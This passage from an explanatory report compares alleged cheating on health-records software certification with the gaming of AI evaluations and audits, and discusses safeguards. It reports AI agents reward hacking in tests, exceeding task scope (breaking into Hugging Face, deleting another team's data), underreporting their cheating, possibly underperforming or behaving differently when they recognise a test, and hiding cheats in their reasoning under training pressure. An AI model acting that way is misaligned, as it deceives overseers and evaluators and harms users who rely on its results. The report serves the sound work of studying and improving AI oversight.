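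Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He said that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model learns from rewards to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. Developers measure loss before this stage, so a company could keep its perplexity at the limit and still make the finished model more capable.

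Ivanov tried to estimate how much this matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models that anyone can download, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose about 52 per cent as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If leading companies' private models followed the same pattern, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially since a real cap would give companies a reason to put far more effort into the later stages of training.

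A capability limit also reverses the usual incentive to cheat. EHR vendors allegedly made their software look more capable than it was, but a developer close to the limit would want its model to look less capable. It could report the score of an earlier version, or train the measured version to predict the chosen text badly. Understating capability is generally easier than overstating it, because the developer does not have to build anything that works. An EHR tester only had to watch the product succeed, but a laboratory checking compliance with a limit would need to establish that it had the company's best model and had drawn out its full ability.

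### How the schemes compare

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Scheme and what it checks | Who sets the criteria | Who picks and pays the auditor | Auditor's access | What a pass brings | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: safety and procedures; applies from December 2027 | EU law and European standards bodies | Mostly no outside auditor; otherwise the provider | The provider's documents and, where necessary, the system | Permission to sell in the EU | National authorities |
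| EU AI Act, general-purpose models: compliance and serious risks; in force | EU law | The Commission | Programming interface and source code, on demand | No certificate | EU courts |
| New York City: bias in hiring tools; in force | City law and rules | The employer | Data on candidates and scores | Lawful use of the tool for a year | No licensing; the city reviews published audits |
| Illinois: procedures; audits from 2028 | The legislature and the developer's own framework | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under security restrictions | Compliance with the act | No dedicated body |
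| California SB 813: risks of AI systems; voluntary, rules due by 2028 | The verifier proposes methods; the state approves verifiers | The developer | By agreement | Evidence a court may consider | The Government Operations Agency |
| AVERI: safety, security and procedures; proposal | Expert standards, law and company policies | The company at lower levels; another payer from level 3 | From queries to full access | Confidence for buyers, insurers and governments | A proposed "auditor of auditors" |
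| Coalition for Health AI: performance of medical AI; plan | The coalition | The developer | The model, tested on independent patient data | A performance report for hospitals | The coalition's certification scheme |
| Perplexity limits: capability, with safety conditions; proposal | AI developers, by agreement | Developers measure themselves | Not settled | Freedom to train up to the next limit | Not settled |

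## Are AI evaluations already being gamed in the same ways?

Most enacted or proposed AI audit schemes have not started, so nobody has had much chance to game them. But AI developers publish scores on public tests when they release a model, and buyers can rely on those scores much as doctors relied on an EHR certificate. Several of the methods alleged against the EHR vendors have close counterparts in these tests. Intent is harder to establish, because outsiders usually have only the scores, whereas prosecutors in the EHR cases had companies' internal messages. Unlike health records software, an AI model can also look for the answers itself or behave differently when it recognises a test.

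### A special version for the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The announcement, which Willison quotes in *llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". LMArena is a website that ranks models by having people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The experimental version came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But this version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, was not the one it had released.

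After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the released version to the leaderboard. It ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

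This resembles NextGen's alleged use of a test-only add-on, but Meta disclosed more than NextGen allegedly did. Meta called the version experimental in both its announcement and the model's name on the leaderboard. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. However, Meta's label did not explain that the score didn't apply to the model people could download. Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that it was experimenting with different versions.

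In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena blamed Meta's "interpretation of our policy". It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and promised to update its own rules.

Meta tuned the model deliberately and chose to advertise the score. Some AI researchers accused the company of trying to manipulate the leaderboard, but the public evidence does not establish that it meant to mislead anyone, since the vague label could have been the result of carelessness. LMArena could check whether the released model performed as well as the tuned one because it could get the released model and test it. If a developer offers a model only through its own servers, outsiders have no copy to compare with the one that earned the score.

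### Publishing only the best attempt

Viztek allegedly repeated failed test scripts until its software passed. An AI developer can get a similar advantage by privately entering several variants of a model on a leaderboard and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that LMArena let a small group of preferred companies do this under a policy it had not disclosed. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries.

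LMArena converts votes into ratings with a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. On its scale, a model rated d points above its opponent should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent.

The method assumes that the results it receives are a fair sample. If a company enters ten variants and withdraws the nine with the lowest scores, the remaining score is the highest of ten rather than a typical one. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. They also entered several private variants on the real leaderboard, where even a few attempts brought large gains.

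Some of the advantage is luck. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model, and each copy receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each copy's rating would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of the ten ratings would be about 10 points too high on average. That could be enough to overtake a close rival, but most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

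This suggests a partial defence of the practice. A company that tries ten variants and releases the most popular one gives its customers a model that voters prefer, although luck slightly inflates its score and the comparison is unfair to competitors that had only one attempt. The defence fails if the company releases a different variant from the one voters preferred, as Meta did with Llama 4.

The companies must have known that they were publishing one result out of several, but they were using an option that LMArena had given them. The evidence therefore shows that they made a deliberate choice, but not that they broke a rule. Much of the responsibility belongs to LMArena, which published the winning scores without telling readers how many attempts the companies had made.

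### Questions the model has already seen

eClinicalWorks allegedly took its sixteen drug codes from the public test script. An AI developer can get a similar result without anybody looking at the test. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and that text may include a test's questions and answers or people's discussions of them. The model may then repeat an answer that it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination.

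One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see how far the score falls. Suppose a model can work out a share *a* of the questions, and has also memorised the answers to a share *m*, spread evenly across the easy and hard ones. It scores *m* + (1 − *m*)*a* on the old test and *a* on the new one, so its score falls by *m*(1 − *a*).

| Share the model can work out | Share it has memorised | Score on the old test | Score on new questions | Drop |
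|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 25% | 92.5% | 90% | 2.5 points |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show why contamination becomes harder to detect as models improve. Both models in the table have memorised a quarter of the test, yet the stronger one's score falls by only 2.5 points because it could have answered most of the memorised questions anyway. With 200 questions in each set, a researcher could just about distinguish a 10-point drop from chance. Detecting a 2.5-point drop would take roughly 1,000 questions in each.

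New questions can also be harder than the old ones by accident, and then even a model that had not been trained on the old ones would score lower. Researchers can check for this by giving both sets to people who have seen neither.

Even a clear drop in score doesn't show whether a company deliberately trained its model on the test or merely failed to filter the test out, because the score would fall by the same amount either way. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the company's internal messages or its records of its training data.

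Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, writes its own test questions and keeps them private "so they stay out of training data", according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. This is safer than ONC's practice of publishing the test data, but when a model runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them for training.

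### Models that cheat on their own

A model can also look up the answers during the test. An EHR product cheated only if someone at the company had designed it to. An AI agent, a model that can run programs and use other tools to carry out a task, may find a way to cheat that nobody gave it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the checks on a task while defeating the task's purpose.

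UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for such behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, where an agent has to find a hidden string of characters by, for example, analysing code or exploiting a weakness in a simulated system. The institute counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It had not prompted any of the models to cheat. A second AI model read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, and marked the violations. The institute regards the figures as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some violations.

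All five models that the institute examined tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Some models searched the internet for ready-made solutions. Others attacked systems that were not part of the task, or probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. In one case, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted an internet service outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

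The institute's staff manually review runs before publishing results to make sure that cheating has not affected them. Without that review, GPT-5.4's score could have been up to 14 percentage points too high if every cheating attempt the monitor caught had succeeded, and the error could have been larger if the monitor had missed other attempts.

When asked about their conduct, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, so asking them was not a reliable way to detect cheating. An auditor who accepted a model's own account would be in much the same position as a certifier who accepted a vendor's attestation.

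The institute cautions that this behaviour does not imply a human-like intention to deceive, and attributes much of the cheating to how developers train their models. The results are not evidence that any developer wanted its model to cheat. A developer that never checked how its model earned a score could therefore publish an inflated one through carelessness rather than fraud.

Instructions and other agents' behaviour can also affect whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Like a vendor with ONC's published script, those agents knew which checks would decide the result.

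Cheating then spread. Of the agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a different problem with no earlier submissions to copy, where 70 per cent of them cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen none.

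When agents in a test share messages or files, one agent may find a shortcut and the rest may copy it. A hundred runs may then provide little more evidence than one, and the tester could greatly overestimate or underestimate how often the model would cheat when working alone.

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

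### How much do cheating rates differ?

Gray Swan's tracker, launched at the start of December 2026, has the widest published comparison of the models considered here. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

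| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
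| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. But chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its behaviour.

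Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than gaming a test. It includes tampering with the scoring, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines it or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. A careless employee might do the same with no score in mind. The tracker's rates are therefore not directly comparable with the British institute's, which came from cybersecurity tests with different rules.

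Any such rate also depends on somebody recognising the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. Efroni therefore builds known opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so that a computer can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count more dependable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may still find others that the test's designer did not anticipate. A capable model might also notice that a shortcut looks like bait.

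### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen had to install special devices to detect an emissions test, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, for example because artificial tasks are tidier than real ones or contain opportunities to misbehave that seem too convenient.

Researchers can measure how well a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use by showing it records of both and asking it to sort them. They can also search its written reasoning for remarks that a situation seems artificial. But a model that recognises a test may not behave any differently. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare how it acts on similar tasks when it believes they are real and when it doesn't.

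If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results can be badly wrong. Suppose an agent cheats on 10 per cent of the tasks it believes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the tester will see cheating in only 2 per cent of runs. If it recognises 95 per cent, the figure falls to 0.5 per cent. The agent would appear to cheat a quarter as often in the second case, although its behaviour on real tasks had not changed.

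A low score on Gray Swan's tracker could therefore mean that a model rarely cheats, that it is good at recognising tests, or both. The published rates are no evidence that the leading models were concealing anything, and better training would be enough to explain their scores. But running more scenarios of the same kind would not rule out concealment, because a model that recognised the first 25 might well recognise the next hundred.

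Evaluation awareness could also make a model look less capable than it is, because the model might withhold dangerous knowledge during a test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it is one way to catch a model cheating or recognising a test, because it can reveal a shortcut that the final answer doesn't show. But training can make this reasoning less revealing.

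In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to the accompanying report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and was not part of any model Google had released.

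During the run, language associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. Anyone monitoring only the language would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

The fall in language was misleading, as a rough calculation shows. If the number of cheats rose by the same 26 per cent as the suspicious features, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its cheats, but in far fewer words.

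Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the model's reasoning, and references to cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But one small run cannot show how strong the effect would be in a leading model.

The episode was an accident, and Google disclosed it. The closest equivalent at an EHR vendor would be an employee who learns not to put a problem in writing, which would leave prosecutors with less evidence. An AI auditor who relies on written reasoning can lose evidence in the same way, even when nobody decides to hide anything, as in this case.

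### Testers who need the developer's permission

Outside testers can test a public model on their own, but they usually need the developer's help to see anything more, such as unreleased versions or incident records. The developer may then set conditions on what they can see or publish. For example, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent external testing, so its readers learn about that testing from the company whose model was tested. They get a full picture only if the testers are also free to publish anything Google leaves out.

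AI evaluators can also depend commercially on the companies they evaluate. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Those sales give it a reason to stay on good terms with companies it ranks, as the EHR laboratories had with vendors. There is no evidence that this has affected its results.

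A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned the kind of employees an outside evaluator may get information from. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

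The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

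OpenAI rejected this, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not specify what information the three had mishandled.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has legitimate secrets, including details that could help someone attack its systems, and an employee can break a rule about them while trying to help an evaluator. An outsider cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The dispute also does not show that OpenAI interfered with METR's findings, which METR had published more than a month earlier.

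The researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. Whoever is right, an employee who is unsure what the rules permit may now decide it is safer to tell an evaluator less.

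## Which safeguards would have stopped the cheating, and would they work for AI?

No single safeguard would have stopped every alleged trick in the health records cases. The table compares the safeguards that change the testing itself. Legal liability, whistleblower rewards, outside overseers and published failures mostly make it more likely that someone discovers a false attestation and that the vendor is penalized.

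| Safeguard | Alleged cheating it would probably have exposed | What could still have got through |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, freshly drawn test data | Hard-coding at eClinicalWorks and Greenway; Viztek's prepared medicine lists | NextGen's add-on, if it really worked |
| Testing the product customers receive, and keeping a copy | NextGen's add-on; Viztek's switching between builds | Hard-coded answers in the product on sale |
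| Unannounced tests in clinics, with new data | All of the above, and Practice Fusion's disabled export | Faults that appear only in unusual circumstances |
| Auditors assigned and paid from a common fund, with repeat checks | The lenient testing that Wilson alleges at InfoGard | eClinicalWorks's codes, if the tester still used the published script |

### Secret test data

Drawing new drug codes for every test would have cost ONC almost nothing. ONC never tried it, so the case for it rests on sampling arithmetic.

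In one respect, an AI model is easier to test this way, because a computer can put thousands of questions to it overnight. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations. A tester would need about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A computer can run that many, provided it can also recognise a dangerous answer. But a chatbot that passed and held 100 million conversations a day could still give up to 10,000 dangerous answers daily.

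Keeping the questions secret is harder. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on a tester's questions. The researchers want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test questions without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive text that would later reveal whether a model had learned from the test, but by then the leak would have spoiled the questions.

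Running the test on a sealed computer could make such promises less important. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype around a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. The developer loads an encrypted model, the auditor loads encrypted questions, and the environment runs the test and publishes a signed result without showing the model to the auditor or the questions to the developer.

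Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the prototype, against $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. The 30,000 conversations, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost about $1,740 instead of $36. Even the higher figure is small beside the price of an audit, but this was a small model, and the prototype ran about a hundred times more slowly. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the cost difference to about five times. In 2025, that protection did not extend across several chips, and the largest models need more than one.

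### The product customers receive

If the laboratory had installed NextGen's main program itself, using the files customers would receive, the temporary add-on would have been missing and the scripted tests would probably have failed. A stored copy of everything used in the test would also have let prosecutors examine the add-on instead of inferring what it did.

Storage is cheap. Delay is the larger drawback, because a vendor could not certify a product before finishing it. NextGen allegedly chose not to wait because a delay "would impact Sales", as the company put it in an internal message quoted by the Department of Justice.

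When an AI model stays on its developer's servers, an auditor sees only its answers, which may not reveal that the developer has swapped in a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed, cheaper version of the same model. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

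Cai and colleagues also describe how a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. This would be the AI equivalent of a test-only version, and it could be as simple as checking each question against a list. Their study is not evidence that any particular company does this.

A provider could also send a small share of ordinary requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a way to detect model substitution and treats this as the hard case. Honest providers choose different settings for the same model, so an auditor who sees unusual answers cannot assume that the provider has swapped it. The method also requires the auditor to have a copy of the genuine model, which rules it out for most leading private models.

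### When a certified model changes

Suppose a bank buys an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. An auditor tries 5,000 times to trick it into revealing one customer's information to another, and certifies it after every attempt fails. On the day of the test, the assistant consists of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a system prompt containing the bank's instructions, a tool for looking up accounts, and a safety filter that blocks suspicious requests.

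A month later, the bank adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to settle complaints without involving staff, and lets it send emails. The developer then loosens the filter because it was blocking too many legitimate questions. The weights have not changed, so their cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, still matches the one on the certificate. But the new instruction may make it easier to talk the assistant into revealing a balance, which it can now email to the wrong person, and the auditor tested neither possibility.

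The fingerprint is still useful because it would expose a developer that had swapped the weights. Schnabl and colleagues' system can also prove to a user that an answer came from the model that earned the published result. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) discusses extending such proof to the rest of the configuration, such as prompts and filters. An auditor could then detect every change, but would still have to test the system to learn whether a change mattered.

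Such changes already happen. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights. In October, Google began redirecting requests for one version of its Gemini model to a newer one, so customers who kept using the old name got a different model.

Facchini also measured how models' behaviour changed over 13 months. Models from five providers acted as investors and judged startup pitches that were identical except for the founder's gender, origin and university. Only one model from 2025 was still available under the same name a year later. It still offered more money to founders from elite universities, but the gap had shrunk by about a fifth, and the overall pattern of bias was significantly different. Facchini could not establish why. OpenAI, which provides the model, acknowledges that changes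 to its infrastructure can alter a model's output.

Repeating the old measurement can also mislead. Among founders that DeepSeek's 2025 model agreed to fund, those from elite universities received about €30,400 more on average than the others. With its successor, this gap fell to €9,400, but the newer model was much more likely to refuse founders from other universities altogether. When refusals are counted as zero, the gap grew from about €31,400 to €75,100.

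#### What should trigger a retest?

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, would record the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions and other components that each piece of evidence depends on. A change might require no action, human review or a new test, depending on its size and what the evidence relied on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar approach for robots, with targeted tests after minor changes and a renewed evaluation when, for example, a robot gains more physical authority.

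Some triggers for a new assessment are unrelated to changes in the product. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls for one at planned intervals, after a failure, and after someone discovers a new method of attack. The rules for the bank's assistant might look like this.

| Event | Does the weights' fingerprint change? | What the auditor would have to test |
|---|---|---|
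| New system prompt | No | The privacy claim, with the new prompt |
| New tool or permission | No | Everything the assistant can now do, including sending data to the wrong person |
| New or altered safety filter | No | Requests it should block, and legitimate ones it should allow |
| Retrained, compressed or replaced weights | Yes | Everything on the certificate |
| New use or group of customers | No | Ordinary and hostile requests from that group |
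| Serious incident or new method of attack | No | Every claim that the event puts in doubt |
| No known change | No | A fresh random sample at fixed intervals |

Retesting after every technical change would be impractical. For two months, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names and recorded the code that OpenAI supplied with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Among the 69,600 codes they collected, each model name had between 37 and 223 different ones, and no code accounted for more than 19 per cent of a model's answers. OpenAI has not explained precisely what the code covers, so many of the differences may be harmless.

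The developer therefore should not decide alone which changes matter. NextGen's later versions inherited a certificate because the company vouched for its own changes. A developer could instead log every change and let the auditor retest a random sample of those the developer considered harmless.

The bank might also not hear about a change in time. Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and that none of their contracts guaranteed a stable model. In the two cases where Facchini could check whether a provider kept its promise, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had each promised six months' notice and given three.

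### Tests in the field

An unannounced visit to a clinic could have exposed more of the alleged cheating than any change in the laboratory. The inspector could have prescribed a drug that was not in the test script and read the message that reached the pharmacy, or tried to export the practice's records after Practice Fusion had allegedly disabled the feature. The repeat readings in Gujarat give some support for such visits. Visits take up clinics' time and can expose patients' data to the inspector, so certifiers could visit only a sample of them.

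Automated tests of each new release would be a cheaper addition. The overseer of eClinicalWorks found that the company was not running all its certification test scripts on every build it planned to release, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia. Running them all could have caught a function that stopped working after an update. But a company that runs its own tests can falsify the results.

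Anonymous testing is easier with AI because an auditor can open an ordinary customer account and test a public model without telling the developer. But the developer's terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and it could close the account or sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a "safe harbour", a rule protecting researchers from both if they act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Anonymous testing still would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

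### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Having ONC assign and pay the testing laboratories would have helped most in a case like Viztek's, where the tester allegedly allowed endless retries. ONC could have funded the tests by charging vendors a standard fee, and had a second laboratory repeat a random sample of them. The Gujarat trial is good evidence that these measures together can make auditors more truthful. Repeating one test in ten would have added about a tenth to the testing bill.

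Brundage and colleagues suggest several possible payers for AI audits, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry levy. They do not yet recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. An insurer at least has a reason to want an accurate audit, since it could lose money by underestimating a risk.

The small number of qualified auditors is a harder problem to fix. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of leading AI models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had 15 to 20. A lottery between two or three firms would give developers little protection from a bad auditor, and would let them guess which one they would get.

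AI also has few large developers to share the cost of audits. Some professions consider an auditor too dependent on a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20 per cent from each. Even paying auditors from a central fund would not end this dependence if developers could still choose which evaluators got early access to their next model. Whoever assigned the auditors would also have to guarantee them that access.

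### Liability for what the developer signs

The False Claims Act gave EHR vendors a reason to be truthful about functions that nobody tested. It did not prevent the alleged cheating, and there is no good evidence of how many other vendors it deterred. Although a signed statement is easy to collect, proving it false can be slow and expensive. The Georgia whistleblowers' case against eClinicalWorks lasted nearly eight years.

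An AI developer's attestation could be just as binding if it were precise. People can honestly disagree about whether a model is "safe", but an investigator can check a claim that a named version revealed private data in none of 5,000 attempts and that the developer knows of no other serious privacy failures. ONC's criteria were similarly precise, which helped the Georgia whistleblowers. One criterion set a minimum strength for the algorithm that detects altered data.

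One false EHR certificate could lead to thousands of false claims for federal payments, but AI has no comparable subsidy. A developer that lied about an audit to win a government contract might violate the False Claims Act, but the damages could be harder to prove. eClinicalWorks argued that a full refund would be wrong because its software had some value. The judge replied that the case concerned incentive payments, not the value of the software. An AI supplier could make eClinicalWorks's argument with more force, because the agency would have bought the software itself.

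### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

If one of the employees who knew about missing functions at NextGen or eClinicalWorks had told ONC early, the agency might have acted before most of the incentive money was paid out. None is known to have come forward, although the False Claims Act already rewarded whistleblowers. Fear may partly explain their silence. In 2020, eClinicalWorks's overseer wrote that the company appeared to "discourage and suppress the discussion of product flaws".

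Where the government had no money to recover from false claims, fines or an industry levy could instead fund rewards for reporting an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for revealing stolen or unaccounted-for computing resources, though only as part of the most demanding audits. A modest bounty may not persuade an employee who owns valuable shares in the company.

Rewards would also attract some unfounded reports, and an employee might reveal details that help criminals attack a system. The law could reduce the second risk by naming a regulator that can receive secrets safely and stating in advance what employees may send it. That protection would be useful even without rewards, since a dismissed employee may struggle to find another job in such a small industry.

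### An overseer the company cannot replace

The eClinicalWorks agreement would have been stronger if the government alone could change the overseer's staff, and if the company had been required to disclose any private settlement with the overseer. But one disputed case is weak evidence. An overseer that nobody can remove may also be incompetent or unfair, so the company needs a way to complain to a body that can investigate.

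A permanent overseer would suit AI better than a yearly audit because it could follow changes to prompts and filters as they happened. It would need direct access to the developer's records, since eClinicalWorks's overseer had passed on false figures from the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. A developer with nothing to hide would then gain little by refusing.

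### Publishing failures

Viztek's customers could see that its software had passed, but not the repeated failures that Wilson describes. If InfoGard had been required to publish every attempt and the version tested, a careful buyer could have asked why the product needed so many attempts. Disclosure also helps researchers, who could use ONC's surveillance records to study faulty products only because certifiers had published the faults.

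Publishing test failures can be unfair to an honest vendor, because a fault in the official tool may cause a test to fail. Vendors may also avoid difficult tests if every failure becomes public, so all vendors should have to take the same minimum set of tests.

The number of attempts is especially important for AI models, whose developers may publish only the best result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their questions, measures and standards of success before they see any results, which makes it harder to quietly drop a test with an embarrassing result. If the details of a failure would help an attacker, the auditor could report the failure immediately and describe the method after the developer has fixed the problem.

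### When there is no right answer

A drug code is either right or wrong, so two competent testers should agree on whether software sent the correct one. AI safety often lacks such a standard. Facchini measured models' preference for graduates of elite universities. An investor might defend that preference as a reasonable guess about who will succeed, while a founder who studied elsewhere might call it unfair. More tests would measure the preference more precisely but wouldn't settle whether it was acceptable.

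Regulators could certify only what they can define exactly, such as whether an assistant reveals private data under specified attacks. That would make results easier to compare, but developers might prepare for those attacks and neglect others, much as EHR vendors prepared for the scripts. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals general and let auditors adapt their methods. This makes the test harder to game, but it gives the auditor more discretion, so who pays the auditor matters even more.

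A model can also recognise a test, a problem that EHR laboratories did not have. Keeping the questions secret may not help if their style still lets the model recognise the test. An auditor could compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in records of real use, but would need the developer's cooperation and would have to protect users' privacy.

### Could a weak audit be worse than none?

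A critic could argue that the EHR programme made some buyers less careful, so a false certificate harmed them more than having none. Certification can also protect established companies. A $300,000 audit would cost a company earning $1 million a year 30 per cent of its revenue, but one earning $1 billion 0.03 per cent. Large companies can also spare more staff for the committees that write standards, and may steer the criteria towards what their products already do.

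Brundage and colleagues argue that even the most limited audit they describe gives outsiders more evidence than a company's assessment of itself. They concede that audits in other fields have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. But an audit can also find honest mistakes, and an imperfect check did find eClinicalWorks's missing export function.

Whether an audit helps buyers depends partly on whether they treat it as a substitute for their own checks. Suppose a hospital's own trial would find 60 per cent of a product's serious faults, and an audit would independently find 30 per cent. If the hospital relies on both, it learns of 72 per cent of the faults. If the audit persuades it to skip the trial, it learns of only 30 per cent. A small clinic that would never have run a trial is better off with the audit, unless the audit leads it to use the product less carefully. These figures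 are invented, but the risk they illustrate is a reason for auditors to publish what they did not test and avoid a simple seal of approval.

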